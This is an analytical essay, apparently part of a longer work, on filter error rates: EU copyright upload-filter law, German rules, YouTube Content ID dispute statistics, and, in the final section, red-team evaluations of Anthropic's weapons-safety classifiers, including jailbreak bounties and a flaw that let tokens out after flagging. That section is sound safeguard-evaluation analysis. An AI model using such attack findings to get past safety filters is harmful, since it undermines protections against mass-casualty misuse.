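In May 2019, a month after the EU adopted the directive, Poland asked the CJEU to annul the filtering duties. It argued that a platform could escape liability only by checking every upload before publication, and that only software could do this. The EU institutions denied that the rules limited freedom of expression. But at the hearing, neither they nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to automatic filters. The Advocate General cited an estimate that YouTube would need about 70,000 full-time employees to review the 432,000 hours of video uploaded to it each day.

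The court accepted this part of Poland's case in April 2022. The duties amount to a prior restraint, a measure that stops people's speech before anyone can hear it. European human rights law does not ban prior restraints, but it requires "a particularly tight legal framework" for them because of the danger they pose to free expression. Safeguards are even more necessary when a machine makes the decision. The court also held the EU legislature responsible for the restriction, even though private companies run the filters.

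The judges still ruled against Poland. They agreed that removing works only after receiving notices would restrict speech less, but found that it would protect copyright less well. They upheld Article 17 because of its safeguards, and interpreted two of them in ways that considerably limit filters.

One requirement is the ban on blocking lawful uploads. Following the earlier SABAM rulings, the court held that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" is incompatible with freedom of expression if it could lead to lawful communications being blocked. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, concludes that a platform's filter must be able to recognise lawful content and not block it automatically.

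The ban on general monitoring also limits what the law can require of filters. Platforms have no duty to block an upload if they would have to assess independently whether it is legal, in light of the copyright owner's information and any exceptions. The law may therefore require a platform to filter out a copied film, but it cannot require the platform to decide whether a remix is a parody.

On a literal reading of "adequately", no real filter passes, because every filter might block something lawful. EDRi's *What happens next with upload filters in the EU* notes that Martin Husovec, a law professor, questioned whether anyone can build the ideal filters that the court prescribed. Moritz Körner, a member of the European Parliament, raised the ruling with the Commission the same year in a formal question, *Filtering systems that are in line with ECJ rulings* (Körner, 2022).

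### Why the Advocate General ranked false positives as worse

Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe had offered a more workable reading in July 2021. His opinion did not bind the court, but it contains the most detailed discussion of filter errors in the case.

The Advocate General began with a disagreement about paragraph 7. Spain and France argued that platforms could block everything that matched an owner's work, as long as users could complain and get lawful uploads restored. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission answered that platforms had to respect lawful uses when filtering, with complaints only as a last resort. The Advocate General agreed with the three institutions and gave practical reasons. Many users would never complain, because they would not know whether their use was lawful, and some would stop posting. People look for clips about current events for only a few days,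 so restoring a clip later would not repair the damage.

He then separated manifest infringements from ambiguous cases. A complete copy of a song is a manifest infringement, even if it has been sped up or mirrored to fool the filter. Platforms must try to block such copies before publication, and the user must then show that the upload was lawful, for instance because they had a licence. A short extract in a longer video, or a work that transforms its source, is ambiguous. If an exception to copyright is "reasonably conceivable", the upload has to go online, and the owner can send a notice explaining why it infringes.

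In his view this showed that the legislature considered false positives more serious than false negatives. Copyright owners cannot demand "zero risk" of infringement if that would mean blocking a significant amount of lawful speech. He proposed that the software reflect this priority through a match threshold. The platform may automatically block uploads that match above the threshold, while for those below it an exception such as quotation is conceivable. Users could also flag an upload as lawful, which would send it to a human reviewer. He wanted public authorities to supervise these settings because he did not trust platforms and owners to agree on them in private.

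He did not require filters to avoid every false positive either. A filter that wrongly blocks a negligible number of uploads complies, though its error rate should be as low as possible. If the available technology produces a significant rate of false positives for some type of work, platforms must not use it for that type.

A court's view of a filter would depend heavily on which error ratio it used. In the invented service from the first section, the filter wrongly blocks only 0.05% of harmless exchanges (its false positive rate), but more than 98% of its blocks are wrong. The Advocate General was concerned about the burden on lawful users, which suggests starting with the false positive rate and then checking it separately for the groups who quote or parody the most.

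The court endorsed the core of his argument, including that platforms must take lawful uses into account when they filter. Its judgment does not repeat his ranking of the two errors or his test for error rates, so those two points carry less authority. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The meaning of additional in the Poland ruling* argues that the judgment requires both flagging before a block and complaints after it.

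The Advocate General's ranking depends on the kind of harm copyright infringement causes. An owner whose song stays online for an extra week loses some money, which the platform can repay. Nobody can take back instructions for a nerve agent once somebody has read them. He also allowed preventive blocking where manifest infringement risked serious and imminent harm. His reasoning therefore supports a presumption in favour of the user when an AI filter handles ordinary ambiguous requests, and a much weaker presumption, or none, on the few subjects where a single missed request could kill many people.

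### Can a platform obey both duties?

Critics of Article 17 object that a platform can be sued wherever it sets its filter's threshold. The platform has to block infringing uploads and let lawful ones through, and changing the threshold to improve one result worsens the other.

The court based its answer on the difference between effort and result. Platforms owe only "best efforts" to stop infringement, but paragraph 7 requires a specific result, that lawful uploads stay available. The second duty is stricter, so when the two conflict, the platform has to let the upload through.

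A law can consistently impose a duty of result for one kind of error and a duty of effort for the other. Amer and colleagues pointed out that a filter can avoid one kind of error completely if its makers do not care about the other. Some filters can therefore satisfy this combination of duties, whereas two duties of result would put every platform in breach. For an AI agent's listed forbidden actions, a regulator could reverse the order, imposing a duty of result for blocking those actions and requiring only best efforts to avoid inconveniencing users.

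Any filter that blocks uploads will sometimes block lawful ones, so the Advocate General had to read a tolerance for negligible errors into Article 17's duty not to block lawful uploads, which includes no such tolerance. Platforms also have a financial incentive to overblock. Article 17 makes a platform liable to copyright owners if it was careless about infringement, but sets no damages for users whose lawful videos it blocked. A cautious company lawyer might well recommend a strict threshold despite that duty.

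### Germany's design for error

Germany's statute of May 2021, the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (UrhDaG), deals with these problems in more detail than the directive does. Under the statute, as under the directive, a platform is not liable for its users' infringements if it fulfils its duties to a high industry standard, taking proportionality into account. The statute also sets out what automatic filters must do with doubtful uploads (text from GEMA, the German society that collects music royalties, 2021).

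The central device is a presumption. The law presumes that an upload is lawful, and the platform has to keep it online until any complaint is over, if the upload meets all of these conditions:

- It contains less than half of any other person's work.
- It combines the extract with other content.
- The use is minor, or the user has marked it as legally permitted.

Pictures are exempt from the limit of half a work, since people usually quote them whole. A use is minor if it takes no more than 15 seconds of a film, video or soundtrack, 160 characters of a text, or 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic, and is either non-commercial or brings in only insignificant income.

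If a filter is about to block a longer extract during the upload, the platform must first tell the user about the owner's request, explain that the use needs a legal basis, and let the user mark it as permitted. If the block comes later, for instance because the owner supplies a reference file after the video is online, the law treats the video as lawful for 48 hours even without a mark, which gives the user time to respond.

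The table applies these rules to invented uploads by an amateur film critic, assuming that the owner has asked the platform to block the film.

| Upload | The platform's first response |
|---|---|
| A ten-minute review with a 12-second clip | Publishes it as a minor use and tells the owner |
| The same review with a 40-second clip, which the critic marks as a quotation | Publishes it and tells the owner |
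| The same review with a 40-second clip and no mark | Blocks it and tells the critic how to complain |
| The whole film | Blocks it |

The thresholds are crude, since a 12-second clip can infringe and a 40-second one can be a legitimate quotation. But a matching filter can measure whether a clip runs longer than 15 seconds, and it can't determine whether the clip is a quotation. The thresholds are also only presumptions, which an owner can challenge.

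While a doubtful upload is online, the platform owes authors appropriate remuneration for it, as it does for all uses that the law presumes lawful. Only a collecting society can claim the money. If the filter misses an infringing clip, the author whose work was used therefore still receives some payment, and users whose uploads are lawful keep their audience.

An owner who disagrees can complain for free, and so can a user whose upload the platform has blocked. The platform must tell everyone involved, let them comment, and have impartial human beings decide within one week of the complaint.

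A platform is not liable for a presumably lawful upload while a complaint is pending, but this protection ends at the one-week deadline even if the platform has not decided. Once it has decided, it owes damages only if it was at fault in how it handled the complaint, though the owner can still get a court order to have the upload removed. A platform therefore pays no damages for wrongly deciding a hard case that it reviewed properly, but it may have to if it never reviewed the case. This rule sets a standard of care for mistakes in judgement, and it is easier to apply than a general inquiry into whether a filter was good enough.

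Two exceptions cover harms too urgent for a week's delay. If a trusted rights holder declares, after a person has checked the upload, that the presumption is wrong and that leaving the upload online would significantly damage the work's commercial value, the platform must block it immediately until the complaint is over. Rights holders can also have the presumptions set aside for films and live broadcasts until the first showing ends. Otherwise, a football league would still be waiting for a ruling days after the match.

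An AI regulator could copy the structure more easily than the numbers. It might let chatbot users state a professional purpose for a borderline request, and give human reviewers a fixed time to decide appeals. But the payment has no equivalent, because nobody can compensate future victims through a collecting society. A false statement of purpose is also more dangerous when it unlocks help with hacking than when it unlocks a film clip. The fast block is a better model for severe risks because it requires a named person's check and a stated reason, and it reverses the default only for the upload in question.

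### Who pays for wrongful blocks

The German statute also has sanctions for each group that might abuse the system:

- Someone who intentionally or negligently demands a block by claiming another person's work, or a work in the public domain, must compensate both the platform and the user. Anyone who does this repeatedly loses access to the blocking procedures for a reasonable period.
- A rights holder who repeatedly misuses the fast block loses access to it for a reasonable period.
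- A user who repeatedly marks uploads falsely loses the ability to mark them, again for a reasonable period.
- A platform that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads by mistake can face a court order to stop, at the request of an association that represents users.

Negligence is much easier for a victim to prove than the knowing falsehood that American law requires. But the German rule on damages covers only false claims about who owns a work or whether it is free to use. Universal did hold rights in the Prince song, so Stephanie Lenz could not have used the German rule. The American statute also covers claims that ignore fair use, provided the victim can prove what the sender believed.

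Platforms face little liability for overblocking in either Germany or the United States. Under the UrhDaG, a platform that overblocks can at most be ordered to stop, and only after repeated mistakes, although a blocked user may have other claims under general contract law. The American safe harbour protects platforms almost entirely from liability for good-faith removals. So even the legal system that treats false positives as the more serious error in principle imposes heavier liability for false negatives. A standard of care for AI filters that mentioned over-refusal but gave it no consequences would probably have the same weakness.

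One clause would help outsiders measure how often copyright filters err, because platforms otherwise hold most of the evidence. It lets qualified researchers obtain data about how platforms detect and block content, unless the platform has overriding interests against it, and the platform can charge them a reasonable amount.

### New rulings and the EU's review

In April 2026, in a dispute over a sample from a track by the German band Kraftwerk, the CJEU gave its first full definition of pastiche, one of the exceptions that platforms must respect. According to Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026), a pastiche must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and use characteristic elements of that work in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue. The dialogue may be a tribute, an imitation of style, or humorous or critical engagement.

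The test for pastiche is objective. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's case note *CJEU*, it is enough if a person who knows the earlier work would recognise the pastiche. A reviewer therefore need not establish what the uploader intended, which makes complaints easier to decide. The ruling changes little for a matching filter, because the software can detect the sample but not the dialogue with the earlier work. It somewhat strengthens the case for leaving ambiguous uploads online.

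In June 2026, the court also narrowed the ordinary exemption for hosts. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that a provider whose algorithms determine how users' content spreads has a degree of control over that content and may lose the exemption. Services outside Article 17 could then find it harder to avoid liability by simply removing content after a notice.

The European Commission is reviewing the directive. It could not assess the overall impact of Article 17 before 7 June 2026, according to its staff paper on small platforms. The Commission's *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules* (2026) announced a call for evidence on how well the 2019 rules work and on possible new measures. The call ran from 18 May to 25 June.

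The filter rules are unlikely to change soon. Szczepanski (2026), in *Copyright*, reports that the Commission prefers a separate "targeted initiative" to reopening a text that caused a fierce political fight. The initiative would cover generative AI and live piracy, among other subjects. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and performers' organisations, expects the proposal in the first quarter of 2027.

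## How often copyright filters err in practice

Two figures for YouTube's Content ID filter seem to conflict, but both can be right because they measure different things. Neither is the share of the filter's claims that are wrong. American and European law both give uploaders some way to contest a wrongful block. YouTube reports that uploaders disputed about one Content ID claim in 200 in 2025, which alone would suggest an error rate well below 1%. Researchers who uploaded thousands of videos to test the filter found error rates of 45%.

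### How Content ID makes a claim

Copyright owners supply Content ID's reference files and tell YouTube who holds the rights to each work and what to do with a matching video. Their instructions can differ by country, so YouTube may block a video in France and leave it up in Canada. Some uncertain matches go into a queue and become claims only after a manual review.

Nearly all of YouTube's Content ID claims are automatic; copyright owners made only 0.31% of them by hand in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Owners chose to leave the video online and earn advertising money from it in more than 90% of all claims.

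YouTube gives few companies access to Content ID. In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access and 4,454 used it, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Smaller owners can pay a service provider to manage their rights through Content ID, or they can send removal requests through a public web form.

YouTube restricts access to Content ID because a single bad reference file can produce thousands of wrong claims. In one case, a news channel submitted NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference file. Content ID then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA. The software had recognised the footage correctly, but the news channel didn't own it.

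A team at YouTube looks for reference files like this one and asks each owner to cut the disputed segment, withdraw the file or request another review. If the owner doesn't reply, YouTube deletes the file and releases every claim based on it.

### From a claim to a lawsuit

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong has to go through up to five stages:

1. **Claim.** YouTube warns uploaders about matches before they publish. They can edit out the material, accept the claim or contest it. A claim alone does not count as a strike against the channel.
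2. **Dispute.** The uploader states a reason, such as a licence, fair use or a mistaken match. According to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the claimant then has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or send a formal removal request. If the claimant does nothing, the claim lapses.
3. **Appeal.** If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal, sometimes only after verifying their identity. The claimant now has seven days, and must either give up the claim or file a removal request under copyright law.
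4. **Removal.** If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and the channel gets a copyright strike. The claimant may schedule the removal for seven days later, which gives the uploader time to avoid the strike by cancelling the appeal or deleting the video.
5. **Counter-notice.** The uploader can send one, and the video goes back up unless the claimant shows within 10 business days that it has started legal action.

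Since September 2022, YouTube has let the uploader of a blocked video skip the second stage. It has also cut the deadline for answering appeals from 30 days to seven.

A claimant who uses all the time available can keep a case going for just over seven weeks, even if the uploader always responds immediately. For a blocked video that goes straight to appeal, the total is about three weeks.

The claimant reviews its own claim at the second and third stages. YouTube says this is because it does not know who has licensed what and cannot decide what counts as fair use. It checks that counter-notices are complete and explain the uploader's rights, but nobody independent rules on the claim unless the case reaches court. The German statute, by contrast, requires impartial people to decide a complaint within a week.

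YouTube handles lost income better. If both sides want to earn money from a video, YouTube keeps running ads during the dispute and holds the revenue for whoever wins. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, an uploader who disputes within five days of the claim protects all the revenue since the claim began. After that, YouTube holds only what the video earns from the date of the dispute, and the claimant keeps the earlier money. A creator who notices a false claim on the eighth day can win the dispute and still lose the first week's income, which may be most of what a video about current events ever earns.

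Strikes are the main risk for the uploader. According to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*, YouTube can terminate a channel with three strikes, removes all its videos, and bars its owner from creating new channels. A strike can expire after 90 days if the uploader completes a short online course. The claimant can file a removal request at any time during a dispute, so contesting a claim on a video that is still online risks the video as well as the revenue.

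### What happened to a billion claims

YouTube's count for the second half of 2023 shows how few cases get beyond the first stage.

| Stage, July to December 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that succeeded | 2,775,188 |
| Disputes that failed | 1,405,147 |
| Failed disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 |
| Blocked videos taken straight to appeal | 94,343 |
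| Appeals of both kinds that succeeded | 97,175 |
| Appeals of both kinds that failed | 81,833 |
| Videos removed after a failed appeal | 13,486 |
| Counter-notices against those removals | 2,996 |

Uploaders won two thirds of their disputes. They did not appeal in 94% of the disputes they lost, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. That success rate does not reliably predict how appeals in the remaining lost disputes would have gone, because over half of the actual appeals were about blocked videos and had skipped the dispute stage.

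The totals for 2025 are larger, but the proportions are similar. Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims, and uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%. They won 67.42% of those disputes, or about 8.7 million, and 75% of appeals. Only 10,698 cases reached the last stage, at which the claimant has to sue or let the video return. Fewer than 1% of those, at most about a hundred, led to a lawsuit.

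YouTube counts a dispute as won if the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer within 30 days, so a success in these figures is not always an admission of error. A label might let a valid claim lapse because the video has only 40 views. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* raises the opposite objection, that a 30-day wait is hardly a result in the uploader's favour.

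The 4.2 million disputes that failed in 2025 are just as hard to interpret, because they show only that the claimants reviewed their own claims and decided to keep them.

### Do few disputes mean few errors?

YouTube treats the low dispute rate as a sign that the system works. In its first transparency report, YouTube (2021) admitted that there are "still errors" but said that uploaders had disputed fewer than 1% of claims, and that those who did had "real recourse" because they won over 60% of the time. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's First Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022) read the figures similarly and argued that whether a claim is unjustified depends largely on who makes it.

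Differences between YouTube's tools give some support to this view. Anyone can use the public web form, and YouTube judged more than 6% of the removal requests sent through it in 2025 to be probable false claims of ownership. Uploaders sent counter-notices against 9.9% of the form's removals, about 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID. Uploaders also dispute owners' manual claims in Content ID about twice as often as automatic ones. Dispute rates therefore seem to rise when claimants are less careful.

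But a removal through the web form also has higher stakes, because it takes the video offline and puts a strike on the channel, while most Content ID claims only redirect advertising money. A hobbyist who earns nothing from a video has little reason to contest a claim that leaves it online, even if the claim is wrong.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, replied that uploaders are afraid to dispute claims. They depend on YouTube for their audience, and a dispute can lead to a removal request, a strike and eventually the loss of the channel. EFF described a music reviewer who accepts every claim, and loses most or all of the direct income from the videos, rather than spend months fighting. Other creators told EFF they had urged colleagues to dispute claims on material they had every right to use, but the colleagues were too frightened.

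By YouTube's own count, only about 0.3% of disputes and direct appeals in late 2023 ended with YouTube removing the video after a failed appeal, so this danger is much smaller than EFF's account suggests. However, claimants answered 81,833 appeals with a removal request, and in 84% of those cases the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video. Some of these uploaders presumably knew they were in the wrong, but others may have had a good case and decided it wasn't worth risking a strike. YouTube's data doesn't show how many were in each group.

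Some errors never lead to a claim. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed creators about copyright moderation and found that most censored themselves, avoided certain material or changed their work before posting. They expected punishment and felt unable to use the appeals process. If a critic cuts a lawful quotation from a review because the filter might flag it, YouTube records neither a claim nor a dispute.

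EFF's stories and these interviews are good evidence that some people put up with wrong claims, but they can't show how many. The table below shows how much the estimated error rate depends on that number. It uses the 2025 totals and assumes, for simplicity, that every claim an uploader defeated was wrong and every claim that survived a dispute was right. The percentages in the first column are invented.

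| Undisputed claims that are wrong | All wrong claims | Share of wrong claims that uploaders disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 11 million | 78% |
| 1% | about 34 million | 26% |
| 10% | about 258 million | 3% |

Every row is consistent with a dispute rate of 0.51%. The first row describes a very good filter whose errors people usually dispute, and the last describes a poor filter whose errors they almost never dispute. To find out which row is closest to the truth, someone has to examine undisputed claims.

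The dispute rate was also 0.51% in the first half of 2021, when YouTube counted 722 million claims and 3.7 million disputes. The steady rate could mean that accuracy has stayed the same as the system has grown, or only that people are as willing to complain as they were then.

Critics can also read too much into the figures. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, also a response to the first report, declared in its subtitle that "overblocking is real". Millions of successful disputes make it very likely that Content ID makes many wrong claims. But copyright owners mostly choose to run advertisements on the videos they claim, so most of the wrong claims probably took income from uploaders and left their videos online. That is a real harm, though a different one from the blocking of lawful speech that worried the European judges.

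People also dispute claims for bad reasons. In late 2023 YouTube refused to forward about 76% of the counter-notices it received against removals, because they lacked required details or did not explain the uploader's right to use the material. YouTube gives the example of someone who wrote only that they had credited the owner.

### Checking takedown notices by hand

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the best-known attempt to examine claims that nobody had disputed, though it is now ten years old and concerned search results. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield drew a random sample of 1,826 removal requests sent under section 512 from the more than 108 million that a public archive had received between May and October 2013. Trained law students compared each request, where they could, with the page it was about.

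Nearly 30% of the requests were questionable in some way:

- In about one case in 25, the material did not match the work at all. A request on behalf of the singer Usher, for example, was aimed at a film called *House of Usher*. Across the whole archive, this would come to about 4.5 million requests.
- Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the work or the copy.
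- About one in 14 raised a question of fair use.

Other requests concerned sites that had already closed, or complaints that had nothing to do with copyright.

A request classed as "questionable" because it raises a fair-use question may still be valid, and one that describes a work badly may still target a pirated copy. Only the mismatches are clear errors, so a strict reader would use about 4% as the error rate and treat the 30% as an upper estimate. However, the reviewers could not see the material in 26% of cases, usually because it had gone offline, and they gave the sender the benefit of the doubt. The true rate of flawed requests could therefore be higher than they reported.

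The sample is narrower than many news reports suggested. Google Web Search received 99.8% of the requests, and the archive contained none for YouTube. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that journalists had turned the result into a statement about all takedown requests. This criticism of the coverage is fair, but Urban and colleagues had themselves warned against extending their figures to other services. Google did help pay for the study, as the title complains, but Urban and colleagues say it neither directed the work nor reviewed the results before publication.

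A second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, came mostly from individuals and small businesses who had written their own notices. Seventy per cent of these raised serious questions, although one person had sent more than half of them. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were on average worse than automated ones. He said in TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* that the problem with automation is that it increases the volume so much that meaningful human review becomes difficult or impossible. Google was acting on 97.5% of requests, so it must have accepted most of the questionable ones.

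Urban and colleagues also interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. Only one service received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and some large services that handled thousands of notices received none. One service said that users are "too afraid" to object. The services also had reasons to be cautious about rejecting notices. One compared it to "betting the company", because a wrong guess could expose it to damages of up to $150,000 per work.

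People fail to dispute notices for different reasons. The law does not require search engines to tell a website's owner about a request, so many targets of the Google notices may never have known about them. Hosting services do have to tell their users, so the more likely reasons there are fear, ignorance of the law and a wait of at least ten days.

The few people who objected were an unusual group. One rights holder had sent nearly 9,000 notices to Google and received seven counter-notices in two years. Two exposed its own administrative mistakes. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites, which knew the rights holder would never sue them there and so could safely object whether or not they were right.

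### Uploading music to see what the filter does

Disputes can reveal a filter's false positives but not the infringing material it misses. YouTube publishes no estimate of how much infringing material Content ID lets through. The nearest figure is the number of manual claims, about 6.9 million in 2024, because YouTube offers manual claiming for videos that the automatic scan missed. This is a rough minimum, since it counts only the misses that owners noticed and acted on.

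Outsiders sometimes find infringing copies that filters missed. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised copies, uploaded between July 2024 and May 2025, that had more than 250 million views in total. Over 200,000 people watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube around the time of its release. A YouTube spokesman responded that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the previous year. This did not address the complaint, because the number of flagged videos does not measure what share of infringing uploads the filter caught.

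To measure both kinds of error, a tester needs uploads for which the right answer is known in advance. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, took this approach. They uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode, so that the public could not watch them, and recorded which ones Content ID claimed. They reported two results:

- an over-enforcement rate of 45%, for videos that the system flagged when it should not have
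- an under-enforcement rate of 45%, for videos that it should have flagged and did not

The two percentages are a false positive rate and a miss rate. They are equal by coincidence, because they are shares of different groups of videos.

Bechtold and colleagues attribute the wrong claims to copyright trolls, people who make money by claiming works they do not own. They do not blame the matching software, which they describe as advanced. If a troll registers an old recording that belongs to nobody, the software will find every copy of it and send the troll the advertising revenue. The Mars rover claims arose in the same way, except that the news channel had apparently made an honest mistake.

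Major record labels used Content ID more effectively than independent ones, so their music was better protected. The system also failed to account for regional differences in copyright protection, even though owners can set a separate instruction for each country.

Bechtold and colleagues attribute these imbalances mainly to YouTube's access policies. An independent label without direct access has to supply its reference files through an intermediary or search for copies itself. YouTube would answer that open access invites abuse, and the record of its public web form supports that. But the audit suggests that restricted access has excluded many honest small labels while still letting trolls in.

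This changes the question of fault for a court. Adjusting the match threshold would fix neither failure, because a troll's reference file matches perfectly and a label that has never supplied a file has nothing to match against. YouTube could still address both by demanding better proof of ownership for old recordings and giving independent labels supervised access. A judge who looked only at the quality of the fingerprinting would conclude that YouTube had been careful and would overlook the part of the system where most of these errors began.

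### Why 45% is not the platform's error rate

The audit's figures describe only the recordings the researchers chose to upload. A test like this is most informative when it includes difficult cases, such as works that a troll might plausibly claim, but these are much rarer among ordinary uploads. Most lawful YouTube videos, such as pet videos and repair demonstrations, contain nothing for Content ID to match.

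A filter's false positive rate can be much higher on difficult recordings than overall. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million lawful uploads contain old recordings like those that attract trolls. The filter wrongly claims 45% of these (450 videos) and 0.01% of the other 999,000 (about 100). Its false positive rate is 45% on the difficult recordings and about 0.055% overall.

If the same service also receives 500,000 infringing uploads and misses 45% of them, it correctly claims 275,000. Only 550 of its 275,550 claims are then wrong, so about 99.8% are right. YouTube could truthfully advertise that figure, but the owners of the material in the 225,000 missed videos would still be entitled to complain about the filter.

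The audit therefore gives no basis for multiplying 2.5 billion claims by 45% and concluding that YouTube makes more than a billion wrong claims a year. To estimate the number properly, researchers would need a random sample of real claims, like the one Urban and colleagues had for search requests, and enough information about each video to judge whether its use of copyrighted material was lawful. YouTube has the claims but often lacks that information, and outsiders have neither.

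The 45% figure is still useful to a regulator because it points to groups whose problems don't show up in the average. Someone who posts performances of very old music may get false claims repeatedly even when the platform's overall rate is tiny. Biologists and security engineers who use AI models can be in the same position.

The audit used private uploads, which copyright owners cannot find and claim by hand, so it probably understates what the complete system catches. It also excludes what happens after a claim, such as a successful dispute, which would correct some of the false positives.

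### Correct matches and wrong claims

A Content ID claim can be wrong because the software mistakes one recording for another, the claimant does not own the recording, or the uploader has a right to use it. Better fingerprints can reduce only the first kind of error, and YouTube concedes that it is "impossible for matching technology" to take fair use into account.

A company can therefore correctly report that its matching is almost always accurate without having measured how often its copyright claims are justified. AI developers could make the same mistake with a filter against weapons-related requests. If they score the filter on whether it recognises that a message is about nerve agents, they will count a refusal to help a hospital toxicologist as a success.

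Dispute records can help regulators judge whether an operator has taken care. Each successful dispute points to a particular reference file or claimant, and an operator that sees 50 successful disputes against the same file and leaves it in place has been careless, whatever its overall dispute rate. The overall rate would make a poor legal target. A developer that offers its users no appeal has a rate of zero, and a platform could lower its rate by hiding the dispute button, shortening the time limit or threatening more penalties. The rate also rises when appeals become easier and safer.

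## Controlled tests of AI safety filters

The researchers who uploaded music to YouTube could measure both kinds of error in Content ID because they knew the right answer for every recording. Tests of AI safety filters work similarly. Testers send requests that the filter should stop, disguise them as an attacker would, and count the harmful answers. They can also send harmless requests and count the refusals, although some of the best-known tests omit this step.

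Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of attacks had produced no complete success against its filter, while a British government institute says it has found a way past every system it has tested. Both reports can be right, because the testers had different skills and defined success differently.

### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first generation of Anthropic's filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to a "constitution", a set of written rules that sorts subjects into permitted and restricted ones. Under the rules on chemical weapons, for example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals. Anthropic turned its rules into a filter in four steps:

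1. A language model trained only to be helpful wrote requests covering every category in the rules, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
3. A language model invented further attacks for the filter to learn from.
4. The researchers added harmless material from contractors and trained two classifiers on the collection. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

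Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing its filter's written rules and generating new examples. Its team found that listing the permitted subjects was essential for limiting wrong refusals. Written rules also let outsiders compare what the developer meant to block with what the filter blocks.

Anthropic then used HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They tried to find a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an answer from an unfiltered model. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. Sharma and colleagues believe the best reports mostly exploited the grading system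 rather than beating the filter.

The exercise also exposed a fault outside the classifiers, which a laboratory test of the classifier alone would have missed. The service could send up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic built better versions but tested them differently.

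| Version | How Anthropic tested it against attacks | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all four weapon types | 183 active participants over thousands of hours | About 44% |
| Improved, all four weapon types | A sample of the attacks people had made on the prototype | About 1.74% |
| Improved, chemical weapons only | A large automated set of jailbreak attempts | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter |

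The paper's abstract reports the thousands of hours of attacks close to the 0.38-point increase in refusals, but the two results come from different filters. A regulator who combined them would wrongly conclude that, by January 2025, Anthropic had shown it had a single filter that was both heavily attacked and barely noticeable to users.

The 0.38-point increase comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, including any that were correct. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the filter also took 23.7% more computing power than running it alone.

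In the automated test, the chemical-weapons version of the classifier blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, and the model without it blocked 14%. Anthropic had kept the jailbreak techniques out of the training data, so they were new to the classifier, but the researchers already knew about them. All the attempts aimed at the same ten questions.

### The 2026 successor

By January 2026, Anthropic's researchers had found two kinds of attack that could get past the 2025 design. Cunningham and colleagues tested three replacements. The first was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The second put a smaller classifier in front of it, and the third, the production version, used a probe for that first check. For each system, they counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

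| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% in the last row with the 0.38% from the year before, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The 0.38% was an increase in refused conversations, for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that a broader filter flagged during a month-long shadow deployment, in which it scored live traffic without acting on it. Within the table, refusals fell by only about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less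 than the final one.

The production version has the lowest rate in the table, 0.00505 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. The same number of attempts at the 2025 design's rate would have produced three or four vulnerabilities instead of one, so the difference could be partly luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds, and the filters protected different models.

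A rate per attempt also falls whenever testers make more useless attempts. Results depend on who the testers are, too. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The computing costs may be the most useful figures for a court weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents. The production version costs about a thirtieth as much to run as the 2025 design. Since Anthropic has published the method, a large developer would now struggle to argue that such filtering is too expensive.

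### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

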